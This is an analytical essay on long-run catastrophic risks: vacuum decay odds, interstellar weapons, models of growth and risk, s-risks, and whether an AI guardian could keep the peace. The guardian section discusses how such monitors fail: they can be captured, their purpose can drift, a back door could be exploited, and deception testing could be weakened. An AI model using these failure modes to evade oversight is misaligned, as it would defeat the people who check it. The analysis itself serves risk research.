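Tiny black holes are the other route. They might help bubbles form, as scratches on the inside of a bottle do. Physicists disagree about this, and according to both Strumia and the essay, decay would more likely remain extremely slow. Making such a black hole would require colliding particles at the Planck energy, where gravity becomes as important as the other forces between particles. With present methods, the accelerator would be nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to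 Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* describes hypothetical improvements that would shrink it to the size of the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around the solar system, so that an advanced civilisation could build it around its own star.

### How the estimate reaches 25%

*Destroying the universe* builds its estimate of about 25% for deliberately triggered decay from a series of separate judgements.

| Judgement | Probability |
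|---|---|
| Measurements of known particles imply a metastable Higgs field | 90% |
| The Standard Model's prediction holds at the necessary energies | 80% |
| The Higgs field is therefore metastable | about 70% |
| If so, a civilisation could prepare the Higgs wave | 10% |
| If so, tiny black holes would trigger decay | 20% |
| If they would, a civilisation could make them | 30% |
| The vacuum is metastable for reasons to do with quantum gravity | 80% |
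| If so, a civilisation could trigger that decay | 20% |

The black-hole route has a 20% × 30% = 6% chance of working if the Higgs field is metastable. Combined with 10% for the wave, this gives about 15%, and multiplying by 70% gives roughly 10% for all decay through the Higgs field. Quantum gravity, the still unknown theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics, adds a separate 80% × 20% = 16%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

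1 − (0.90 × 0.84) ≈ 24%

Assuming independence makes only a modest difference. The total would be 16% if quantum-gravity decay were possible whenever Higgs decay was, and 26% if the two were never both possible.

A greater concern is that the 16%, the larger part of the total, has weaker support than the Higgs figure. The Higgs figure comes from a theory that physicists can calculate with, whereas the 16% comes partly from string theory and partly from what the essay calls a guess about technology. String theory is a proposed theory of quantum gravity in which nearly every possible vacuum is metastable. Halving or doubling the 16% would be reasonable.

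Some of these judgements could change soon. A better measurement of the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, could show whether the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum. According to the essay, that measurement is not expected until at least the early 2030s, when an upgraded Large Hadron Collider starts to publish results. The disputes about black holes and electron beams need calculations more than experiments, and a superintelligence could probably settle them long before anyone could build the machines. Astronomers might also settle the black-hole question by accident if they found a very small black hole evaporating. It would already have passed through the sizes most likely to start a bubble, so our survival would show that black holes do not trigger decay.

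Physicists can also imitate the process in experiments on Earth. Four of the physicists in the survey wanted laboratory studies of similar changes in materials such as liquid helium. Kong (2026), in *Did Chinese scientists simulate what could be the 'end of the universe'?*, reports that a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing says it has recreated the core mechanism of false vacuum decay. Such work can test calculations about how bubbles form, but it cannot show whether our vacuum is false. According to the essay, the quantum-gravity question is unlikely to be settled by any method.

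The danger from vacuum decay depends as much on the size of the equipment needed to trigger it as on whether it is possible. Anyone could build Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass and batteries, whereas an accelerator longer than the distance to the Moon would take a large industrial economy and be hard to hide. If triggering decay requires a machine that large, a sect with a secret laboratory could not do it, but an independent star system might. An inexpensive method that nobody has thought of would put it within the sect's reach.

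### Outrunning the bubbles

No shield could stop a full-sized bubble. Strumia speculates that beams pressing on a newly formed bubble from every side might hold it back, but in one example, after less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second, this takes more energy than the bubble has released. Only people who had the beams ready before they made the bubble could try this, so it is no defence against an enemy.

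The remaining defence is distance. Because the universe is expanding, no signal or bubble that starts today can ever get beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon. *Destroying the universe* uses this limit to estimate how much of a civilisation would survive if some of its members set off bubbles.

In the simplest version, people spread out from our galaxy at the speed of light, and each galaxy they settle has some chance of starting a bubble as soon as they arrive. The essay measures distance on a scale that expands with the universe and sets the event horizon at 1. A bubble that starts at distance x from home also starts later, so it can cover only a distance of 1 − x. A galaxy at distance r is lost if any bubble starts close enough to reach it. The places from which one could do so form an egg-shaped region containing (1 − r²)/8 of the whole volume. If the expected number of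 bubbles is N, the galaxy's chance of survival is

e^(−N(1 − r²)/8)

At the centre (r = 0), this is e^(−N/8). At the edge (r = 1), it is 100%, because a bubble that starts behind the settlers moves no faster than they do. Averaging this over all the galaxies gives the share that survives.

| Expected number of bubbles | Share of settled galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 11% |
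| 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012% |

When N is large, the share of galaxies left untouched is about 12/N. A thousand bubbles would destroy nearly everything near the centre but still leave more than 1% of the galaxies untouched, almost all of them near the frontier.

Real settlers would travel more slowly than light, which helps the bubbles, but they might also take a long time to learn how to trigger decay, which helps the settlers. A later bubble has less time to spread before expansion puts the remaining galaxies out of reach. In the essay's model, settlement outruns the bubbles if its speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is greater than

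e^(−delay / Hubble time)

The delay is the time between settling a galaxy and starting a bubble there. The Hubble time, which measures how fast the universe expands, is about 14 billion years. If the delay is a billion years, settlers have to average about 93% of the speed of light, including stops to build new ships. If it is only 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross a large galaxy, they have to average 99.9993%. If settlers are too slow, bubbles can reach every galaxy they have settled, and the surviving share falls exponentially as N grows.

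So fleeing would save a worthwhile part of a civilisation only if expansion were extremely fast or the weapon very hard to invent. The model may understate the value of fleeing, because it counts only galaxies that no bubble ever reaches. A galaxy destroyed after five billion years would still have had five billion years of life. This would not help people near the centre, where a bubble from their own galaxy could arrive at any time.

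### Ordinary weapons between the stars

Vacuum decay is speculative, but projectiles and lasers certainly work. In 2025 JordanStone thought that technology might favour attackers in a war between stars. Finnveden expected defence to win, partly because an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area to destroy something very far away, and the target can avoid the attack by moving unpredictably. Finnveden was not very confident, and put the chance that offence wins somewhere below 50%.

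The numbers support the argument for small targets. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away. An attacker there sees where a target was 4.2 years ago, and a laser beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict the target's position 8.4 years ahead. If a space habitat ten kilometres wide accelerated steadily in a secret direction at a billionth of Earth's gravity, then after 8.4 years, ignoring the pull of its star, it could be anywhere within about 340,000 kilometres of where the attacker expected it. A beam wide enough to be sure of hitting it would have to cover nearly five billion times the habitat's own area. An attacker further away would have to cover a much larger area.

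A planet cannot dodge a missile, and even a target that can move unpredictably gains little, because the missile can correct its course as it approaches. The defender therefore depends on warning. Light from a launch at the nearest star would arrive more than four years ahead of a missile travelling at half the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning falls to about 15 days, and at 99.99% to less than four hours. These figures assume that somebody is watching the right star and recognises the launch.

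JordanStone suggests surrounding star systems with massive fields of debris to destroy anything that arrives at such speeds. At half the speed of light, hitting a one-gram grain releases about as much energy as 3,300 tonnes of TNT. A shell at Earth's distance from the Sun, with one such grain per square metre, would need about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Building it would be a huge project, though much smaller than settling the galaxy, and the grains would not stay in place by themselves. An attacker could respond by sending a cloud of small missiles behind a shield, and the defender could then add more grains.

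Whether a civilisation can stop self-replicating machines may depend on how early it notices them. JordanStone thinks defenders could probably stop them fairly easily unless somebody released them in an uninhabited star system and they had time to multiply. If the machines doubled in number every year, one would become about a thousand in ten years and a trillion in forty. A civilisation would therefore have to watch empty systems as well as inhabited ones. Settlements might also be able to defend themselves against strange matter by detecting it and driving it off with particle beams.

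By February 2026 JordanStone had come to expect that fundamental physics would ultimately favour defence. He added that the size of the advantage also matters and is hard to estimate. If an attack takes ten times the resources of the defence against it, two equal neighbours are safe from each other, but an empire of a thousand systems can still overwhelm a single system. A modest advantage for defenders protects a civilisation only if power is spread fairly evenly or the weaker systems help one another.

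JordanStone still lists vacuum decay and faster-than-light travel as dangers that may have no defence. Faster-than-light travel would let an attacker arrive before anyone could see the attack coming, but nobody knows how to do it, and most physicists doubt that it is possible.

New physics would help to settle the argument about exotic weapons, but the argument about ordinary ones mainly needs careful engineering estimates of the resources required to destroy a well-prepared star system and to protect it, allowing for guided missiles, decoys and the range of the defender's telescopes. If protection took fewer resources at every scale, Torres's fear of constant war between the stars would be much less justified. It might also turn out that moving habitats can be defended but planets cannot, in which case people who wanted to be safe would have to give up living on planets.

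## Do wealth and larger possible gains bring more danger?

A rich civilisation could afford debris shields, telescopes that watch empty star systems and disease sensors in every town, but also larger arsenals and riskier experiments. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) weighs the two effects in an economic model and finds that the risk of catastrophe can rise as technology advances and then fall. In the model, people at first want the benefits of each new technology more than they fear it. Once they are rich, a little more consumption hardly matters to them and they have more to live for, so they give up much more for safety.

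### How wealth could buy safety

Suppose A is the most a society could consume with its present technology, and x is the fraction of A that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky but profitable processes or by paying for things like disease detection. The hazard rate, per year in this model, is

h = k × A^α × x^β

Here k sets the overall level of danger, α is how fast danger grows with technology, and β is how strongly restraint reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same fraction x, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old standard of living instead, x halves and the hazard falls by half. The hazard can fall this way only because β is larger than α. If β were not larger than α, growth would create danger at least as fast as restraint removed it, and only giving up almost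 all consumption would prevent an eventual catastrophe.

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over all future years. This chance is above zero only if H is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough. A rate of 1/t in year t would fall too slowly. The chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 2,000 would be one half, as would the chance of surviving from 2,000 to 4,000, and so on for each doubling. Catastrophe would therefore be certain eventually, even though the yearly risk kept falling towards zero.

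How fast the hazard falls depends on a number, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to 1/2^γ of what it was. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner who weighs consumption against survival will leave some chance of surviving for ever only if γ is greater than 1. In that case the hazard eventually falls each year by a fraction

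g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. The table uses the simulation's values for α and β, with 2% growth.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Hazard in the long run | Any chance of surviving for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | Settles at about 0.5% a year | No |
| 1 | 50% | Falls like 1/t | No |
| 1.5 | 35% | Halves about every 170 years | Yes |
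| 2 | 25% | Halves about every 100 years | Yes |
| 3 | 13% | Halves about every 70 years | Yes |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from other economists' work. In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year now, peaks in about 25 years at just under 0.2%, and then declines. The chance of surviving for ever is about 65%.

Restraint would require people to give up a lot of consumption. At the long-run rate, the share they consume of what they could falls by 1.2% a year, so after a century it would be only about 30%. Their consumption would still grow, but by 0.8% a year instead of 2%.

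This model largely meets Thorstad's objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier model, because here technology directly raises the hazard. It still assumes that a society can make itself safer by holding back, which is less plausible for a weapon that someone could make in secret.

### What happens when AI speeds up growth

Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest in *The Economics of p(doom)* that once machines can do all the work, economic growth could approach 20–30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. Whether growth that fast would be safe depends on where the danger comes from.

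Whether faster growth reduces risk depends on where the risk comes from. If it comes from living with dangerous technologies, faster growth helps, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage on the way to a safer one. If it comes from inventing them, as in Bostrom's urn, where each invention is a ball drawn from the urn, speed makes no difference, because society draws the same balls either way. If several new technologies are more dangerous together than one after another, faster growth increases the risk.

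To compare these cases, suppose the hazard is also proportional to the speed of invention raised to a power z. If growth becomes ten times as fast and society is as careful as before at each level of technology, total risk is multiplied by 10^(z − 1).

| What the danger depends on | z | Survival at 2% growth | Survival at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long people live with each technology | 0 | 65% | 96% |
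| How many inventions they make | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| How many they make at once | 2 | 65% | 1% |

If a society became more careful as invention sped up, a burst of growth might reduce total risk even with z at 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner get this result partly by assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as testing sewage for new diseases does. They acknowledge that this assumption would not hold for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

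In their most worrying example, technology accelerates while safety keeps improving at its own pace. Total risk can then go from finite to infinite, so a civilisation that might have lasted for ever is certain to end. A singularity could easily have this effect if AI sped up invention but treaties still took ten years to negotiate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised paper with the same title, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping growth altogether, but it does not show that the fastest possible growth is safe.

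### How much risk a larger prize is worth

Larger gains could also tempt people to gamble. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the largest one-off chance of human extinction that a society should accept in exchange for AI that makes it much richer. Jones had misaligned AI in mind, but the same calculation applies to any gamble with everyone's life, including a physics experiment that an aligned AI carries out on request.

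| γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is close to 1, a large enough gain in consumption justifies almost any risk, but when γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than fast growth does. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. That value is 6 now and cannot exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth. Extra years of life do not lose their value in this way, which is why a lower death rate raises the acceptable risk so much.

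Jones's reasoning also implies that people would accept less risk as they grew richer. With γ at 2, an average American today should accept an annual extinction risk of up to about 1.7% for 10% growth, while someone ten times as rich should accept only about 0.14%. If aligned superintelligence had already made people rich and long-lived, they would have little reason to take large risks for more wealth or even longer lives.

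One result points the other way. Jones finds that if AI halves the death rate and people give the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. In that version, the lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever, so the future counts for about eleven times as much, and a one-in-eleven chance of getting that future is enough. The 91% figure depends heavily on that assumption, so it is weak guidance on how people should treat such a risk of extinction. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and accepts that many would disagree.

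People may be willing to pay a lot for safety without being able to buy much of it. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from that figure and assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

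*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) suggests that the benefits of AI may arrive more slowly than the dangers. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each and AI makes nine of them instant. The job still takes an hour, because somebody has to do the tenth. But an attacker needs to break only one step to stop the whole job. AI may therefore help people break things before it has created the wealth that would pay for protection.

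### When nobody chooses for everyone

All these models have a single decision-maker. In a student thesis on AI races, Currie notes that earlier papers mostly consider what a benevolent planner would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their policy result holds only if governments balance consumption against safety, or eventually will.

In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter who appears to be Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can make people spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are, so the level of consumption is not the main factor. This fits Shulman's later optimism, which relies much more on enforceable treaties than on wealth.

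A simple case shows when wealth would help. Suppose a state can add a chance r of universal catastrophe by building a new weapon, and that without the weapon it faces a chance q of conquest. Let V be the value of its future and L what it would lose through conquest. It will build the weapon if

q × L > r × V

If growth increases the value of a state's future (V) but not its loss from being conquered (L), the state eventually stops risking the end of the world. But a richer state also has more to lose to a conqueror. If it would always lose 80% of its future, L grows in proportion to V, and wealth doesn't change the risk the state would accept. With q at 5%, it would accept up to a 4% risk of ending the world, however rich its people were. Growth therefore makes rivals more cautious only if conquest would take a smaller share of their future as they get richer.

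Rivals also limit how much time anyone can spend on safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers an AI developer that must finish its work within 30 months, before a rival catches up. At full speed, the work would take 18. Keeping the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling would take at least 17 months of nothing but safety research. If that research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could not meet both the deadline and the risk ceiling, however much it was willing to spend. Gan's example concerns misaligned AI, but a state trying to finish its disease defences before a dangerous technique spread would have the same problem.

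Growth does even less to restrain a sect that wants everyone dead. Its members don't become more cautious as their lives improve, and they can afford more. A weapon that costs a thousand years' income today would cost ten years' income if everyone became a hundred times richer. Wealth helps against such people only if others spend it on finding and stopping them. So wealth can still reduce danger by making people more cautious in a world with aligned AI, but mainly where an agreement or authority already binds everyone who could cause a catastrophe.

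### Safer, with more to lose

The potential loss from a catastrophe can grow even as its probability falls. For example, technology might cut a world's chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% while raising the value of its future from 6 units to 6,000.

| World | Chance of catastrophe | Value at stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 6 | 0.6 |
| Ten times safer, a thousand times as valuable | 1% | 6,000 | 60 |
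| Ten times safer, same people with unlimited wealth | 1% | 7 | 0.07 |

The expected loss in the second world is a hundred times that in the first, although each person in it is a tenth as likely to die in a catastrophe. Preferring the first world for this reason would be odd, since its expected value is 5.4 units and the second world's is 5,940. The larger stakes are a reason to spend more on prevention, because removing a tenth of the risk is worth 0.06 units in the first world and 6 in the second.

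The last row uses Jones's scale with γ at 2. Because extra wealth adds so little to an already comfortable life, the expected loss falls by almost nine-tenths. A thousandfold rise in the stakes would require far more people or far longer lives, and an ethical view that counts every additional happy life as a gain. Someone who thinks only the well-being of existing people matters could accept every forecast about space settlement and still deny that the stakes had risen much.

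Higher stakes can change the probability of catastrophe indirectly, by changing what people do. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, merely expecting a better future makes society more careful today. A bigger prize might also give rivals more reason to fight, depending on what they want. On Jones's scale, a person who already consumes 500 times as much as an average American should risk no more than about one chance in 7,000 of dying to double that consumption. Two such people would divide the Moon rather than fight over it, so abundance makes peace easier between people whose wants can be largely satisfied. But a sect that wants as many converts as possible may value twice as many converts twice as much, and might accept nearly a 50% risk of destruction to get them.

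### Could the worst futures grow with the best?

The models above set the value of death at zero and leave out outcomes worse than death. Researchers use the term "s-risk" for the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in the Earth's history. Their central argument is that creating happiness and creating misery take much the same resources and knowledge. A civilisation that could run a trillion conscious minds on computers, and understood them well enough to make them happy, could also make them miserable. Nobody knows whether software can be conscious. If it cannot, far fewer beings could suffer, but a civilisation spread over many planets could still contain enormous numbers of miserable people and animals.

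Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) distinguishes suffering that arises as a by-product from suffering that somebody causes on purpose. The first kind requires only indifference. People already raise and kill tens of billions of land animals a year, though very few people want the animals to suffer. A future firm might find that slightly distressed digital workers get more done, or run millions of simulations without checking whether the creatures in them feel pain. An AI aligned with the firm's owners would help them do this unless the owners cared about the suffering or somebody made them stop.

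People might deliberately cause suffering out of hatred or revenge, but they could also do it to gain leverage in bargaining. Suppose one state cares about all conscious beings and its rival does not. The rival could threaten to create a billion minds in agony unless the first state gave up its claim to the Moon. The first state is vulnerable to this threat because it cares about those minds, and better technology would let the rival threaten even more suffering. If the threat works, nobody suffers. But others will soon stop believing a power that never carries out its threats, so it may carry one out to protect its reputation.

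Optimists reply that almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake, while many people want happiness, friendship, knowledge and beauty. They therefore expect far more resources to go into good lives than bad ones. They also expect a civilisation trying to create happiness to get more of it from each computer than a careless firm gets misery, because deliberate effort tends to achieve more than accident. Avoiding cruelty may also become easy. If people can grow meat without animals, or design workers that never feel distress, even mild concern might be enough to end the cruelty.

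This reply seems persuasive about most by-products, but in the growth models, rich people pay for safety because their own lives are at risk. The victims of indifference have no money and no vote, so their protection depends on how much others care. The reply is weaker still against threats, because a blackmailer does not need to enjoy suffering and has a reason to make it as terrible as possible. The best answer to threats is that two powers able to verify each other's promises would both do better by making a deal. Baumann has also suggested giving an AI a harmless substitute goal, so that a blackmailer would threaten that goal instead of real minds. Either remedy might fail if the powers misjudged each other, or if one of them had built its AI in a hurry.

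The whole disagreement can be put in one line. If a civilisation has resources K, uses a share a of them for happy lives and a share b for miserable ones, and counts a unit of misery as w times as important as a unit of happiness, the value of its future is

K × (a − w × b)

A larger K makes a good future better and a bad one worse, but cannot turn one into the other. If 90% of resources support happy lives (a) and 0.01% support miserable ones (b), the future is good unless w is above 9,000. If most resources instead go to things that feel nothing, so that a is only 1%, the limit falls to 100. Optimists sometimes overlook this second case. Showing that few people want suffering gives us reason to expect a small b, but a could still be small too.

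The sizes of a and b are very hard questions of fact, which depend on whether digital minds can feel, how often threats end in violence, and whether the worst experiences technology could create are more intense than the best. The weight w depends partly on a person's values. Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally would set it at 1. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for one life of torture would set it at infinity, and any b above zero would then make a larger civilisation worse. Others hold that creating a miserable person is wrong but that failing to create a happy one harms nobody, which leaves the new happy lives out of the sum.

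These differences also affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. If 99% of resources supported wonderful lives and 1% supported terrible ones, a person with w at 1 would say that civilisation had achieved nearly everything it could. A person with w at 100 would consider the same civilisation worse than an empty universe. Better forecasts could bring them closer on how likely such a future is, but they would still disagree about whether to prevent it if the only alternative were no future at all.

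## Could a guardian keep the peace without becoming the danger?

Most of the remedies described so far need an enforcer. Shulman's treaties need AI police, the growth models need a government that can restrain risky technology, and a galaxy of independent settlements needs something to stop the most reckless one. An enforcer able to prevent every catastrophe would have more power than any government in history. Everyone else would depend on its competence, its honesty and its idea of what is good.

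### Designs for one planet and for many

Bostrom's two remedies for a vulnerable world are preventive policing to stop individuals and small groups before they act, and global governance to stop states from striking first or ruining a shared climate. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software checks the recordings for signs of weapon-making and alerts human officers if it finds any. Aligned AI would make such a system cheaper, and perhaps less intrusive, since it could check a recording without a person seeing it.

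Police on Earth can reach a suspect within hours, but help from another star takes years. JordanStone therefore suggested in 2025 that superintelligent monitors travel with the settlers, each able to act alone while coordinating with the others. He listed six conditions that such a guardian would have to meet:

- It spreads ahead of human settlement, or at least along with it.
- Nobody can overthrow it, manipulate it or get around it.
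- It knows every possible route to a galactic disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
- It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
- It has enough power, or can call on enough, to stop anyone from causing them.
- It can find new alien civilisations and either join them or work with them, so that the other conditions still hold.

JordanStone compares this guardian to God because it would have to know every danger, see every attempt and be able to stop every one. He doubts that anything less than a superintelligence could foresee what might happen in hundreds of millions of star systems over billions of years.

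The conditions require the guardian to have enormous knowledge and power, but the only moral requirement is that it prevent astronomical suffering. JordanStone suggests a back door that would allow a galactic disaster if the guardian fails at this, because he thinks endless suffering could be worse. But anyone who wanted to end the world would look for that way around the guardian.

Local monitors could also become a danger. If each one had the same independent chance of starting a disaster as an unsupervised settlement in the earlier example, the guardian would add as much risk as it removed. Identical monitors would avoid this problem only if their shared design were sound.

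### Less power, less divergence or fewer actors

By 2026, JordanStone thought his first plan was not very good. He now argues that galactic disasters become inevitable when actors in space are powerful, divergent and abundant, and that removing any one of these features would greatly reduce the danger. He also wants people to keep their freedom, have good lives and use what space offers, which rules out the crudest solutions.

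A law could cap each society's resources below what it would need to start a disaster. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else could then contain any society that broke the cap. The enforcer would also have to stop neighbours from pooling their resources, which means overseeing their communications and drawing their borders. JordanStone worries that this conflicts deeply with free will. A cap would also do little about dangers that need few resources, such as a small self-replicating machine. If societies enforced the cap on one another instead, there would be no central enforcer to corrupt, but a few societies that thought the cap foolish could combine and break it.

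JordanStone quotes another suggestion, from Jacob Watts, to build monitors into every society's infrastructure. They would look only for attempts to cause a disaster, immediately delete all other data, and alert others instead of using force. This seems the most promising way to limit a guardian's power, because a system that can only raise an alarm is much less useful to a tyrant than one that can also use force. But somebody must still respond to the alarm, and whoever can change what the monitors look for could make them look for dissidents.

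People could reduce divergence by sending the same AI to every star system and updating it centrally as they learned about new dangers or better moral arguments. This would make behaviour more predictable, but a single bad update could reach everyone. Societies could instead travel apart at nearly the speed of light until the expansion of the universe separated them for ever. JordanStone thinks this would waste resources that could have gone into "cathedrals and happy experiences".

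The simplest way to have fewer actors is for everyone to stay in the solar system, but JordanStone rejects this because it gives up nearly everything beyond it. Machines could instead gather energy from other stars while all the people lived near the Sun or in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. People might also stop wanting to settle the stars. Similarly, governments once expected to mine and divide Antarctica, but now they mostly keep it for wildlife and science.

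All these plans become harder if aliens exist. Humans could limit their own numbers and power, but those limits wouldn't apply to anyone else, and a small, cautious civilisation might have no influence over how others behaved. JordanStone finds this uncomfortable, because it would be a reason to expand quickly.

### How a guardian fails

Let r be the chance of catastrophe per century without a guardian, m the fraction of that risk that the guardian fails to prevent, and g the chance per century that the guardian itself causes a catastrophe. If these are small, the total risk is about

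m × r + g

If r is 1%, m is 1% and g is 0.1%, the total risk is 0.11%. That is about a ninth of what it was before, but the guardian now accounts for more than 90% of it. Over 1,000 centuries, the guardian has only about a 37% chance of never causing a catastrophe. Making it more watchful lowers m, but after a certain point this hardly reduces the total, and the extra power may raise g.

The guardian could miss something that nobody knew was dangerous, because it cannot look for a process that no physicist has thought of. It could forbid all unfamiliar experiments, but that would also prevent the research that might reveal the danger.

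The guardian would also accuse innocent people. Suppose it catches nearly all of Bostrom's 8,000 or so people willing to end civilisation and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. In a world of eight billion, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, so about 99% of suspects would be innocent. That error rate might be tolerable if the guardian only questioned suspects, but not if it imprisoned them.

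Somebody might also capture the guardian. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, argues that putting ultimate power in one organisation encourages a fierce struggle to control it, which ruthless people often win. A central system is also an attractive target for attack or extortion, and a single failure in it can affect everyone. According to the same post, a single organisation would probably test its AI for deception less thoroughly than many competing ones would, which could undermine the assumption that the guardian is aligned.

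Even without a coup, the guardian's purpose could drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose resetting its AI to a tested state, but this would not stop the people in charge from giving it new tasks. They could start by having it look for pathogens, then tax evasion, then criticism of the government.

A guardian could also serve a tyrant reliably, since obedient AI would not mutiny or go on strike. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies.

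### How many powers are enough?

MacAskill's argument for fewer independent powers is only that they would probably fight fewer wars. This does not show that one power would be best. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models the choice in terms of how many people should share control of the future.

In the model, a few powerholders have the right values and want to do as much good as possible. A few rivals want distant resources for incompatible purposes, and most people are content with what they can get nearby. There may also be rare destroyers, any one of whom would ruin everything if able to do so alone. If these altruists, rivals and destroyers make up shares p, q and d of the population, then N powerholders achieve, on average, about this fraction of the possible value:

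p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N] × (1 − d)^N

The part in square brackets is the chance of having at least one altruist or rival, and the last part is the chance of having no destroyer. The table uses Forethought's example of one altruist and one rival per 10,000 people, and an assumed rate of one destroyer per million.

| Powerholders | Value achieved if nobody can destroy everything alone | Value achieved if anybody can |
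|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

Forethought's own best range for the number of powerholders is 10,000 to a million. It thinks the true figure is probably higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The models' inputs are guesses, but having one ruler turns out very badly across a wide range of them. A lone ruler may also hear only from flatterers, while even ten or a hundred equals could challenge one another's values.

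The case for fewer powers applies only to people who can cause a catastrophe alone. Ten thousand people could share control of one arsenal that none of them could use without the others. This would keep many points of view while leaving very few ways to start a disaster.

The danger of war still has to be weighed against the danger of tyranny. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility. Martin rates worldwide totalitarianism that cannot be resisted as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, and thinks a milder increase in authoritarianism is more likely and would probably not last.

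Those ratings support accepting some concentration of power to prevent war. But Martin describes them as first impressions, and they rest partly on how rare totalitarian states were in the past, when rulers still needed human supporters. In one of Martin's scenarios, surveillance that really is necessary to stop dangerous uses of AI expands into permanent control. Martin concludes that no single strategy is enough, since measures against terrorists can make tyranny easier.

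A coalition might reduce both dangers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should happen if the first project to build AGI becomes powerful enough to be effectively a world government. It tentatively favours a project run by several democratic governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

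Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that no country could take over by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. The coalition would give countries outside it large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly because they might otherwise steal the AI or attack the project. The arrangement would expire after a set time, and its members would have to negotiate a new one.

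This is a better starting point than a single state, but it leaves most of the world without a vote. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds far more moral diversity than going from a hundred million to eight billion. That may be true, but the people left out could reasonably care more about being excluded than about overall diversity.

### A safe order built on a mistake

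Suppose the guardian works, nobody captures it, and a hundred billion people live happy, free lives on Earth and beyond. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, calls this "common-sense utopia" and argues that it could still fall far short of what was possible.

History gives some reason to take this seriously. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies that accepted slavery, the subjection of women or savage punishments, and even the victims often did not see that these were wrong. A future society could make an equally serious mistake about digital minds, for example by owning billions of them and designing them to enjoy their servitude, so that none complained. Giving them full voting rights might also be a mistake if they soon outnumbered humans and did not share the human values that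 mattered.

Other mistakes would be just as hard to notice. People might fill the galaxy with blissful minds that never learn or love anything, when knowledge and friendship matter too. Or they might insist on rich, varied lives when only the quality of experience matters. They might let whoever arrives first claim the stars, or ban something extremely valuable because it seems unnatural.

Good intentions do not prevent such errors. An AI can do what its user asks, or what most people now value, without doing what those people would value after much more thought. Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to build AI that does what its user asks. Even an AI that sincerely tried to do good could hold a false theory of consciousness and treat suffering minds as tools.

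To show how much one mistake could matter, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If a society scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth, its average score is 0.73, but the product is 0.03. If all five scores are random and independent, the product also averages about 0.03, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half the value of the best feasible one.

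The result depends on the five factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be better at other moral questions too. If all five scores were always equal, the average product would rise to about 0.17. The model also cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing, because no factor can be negative.

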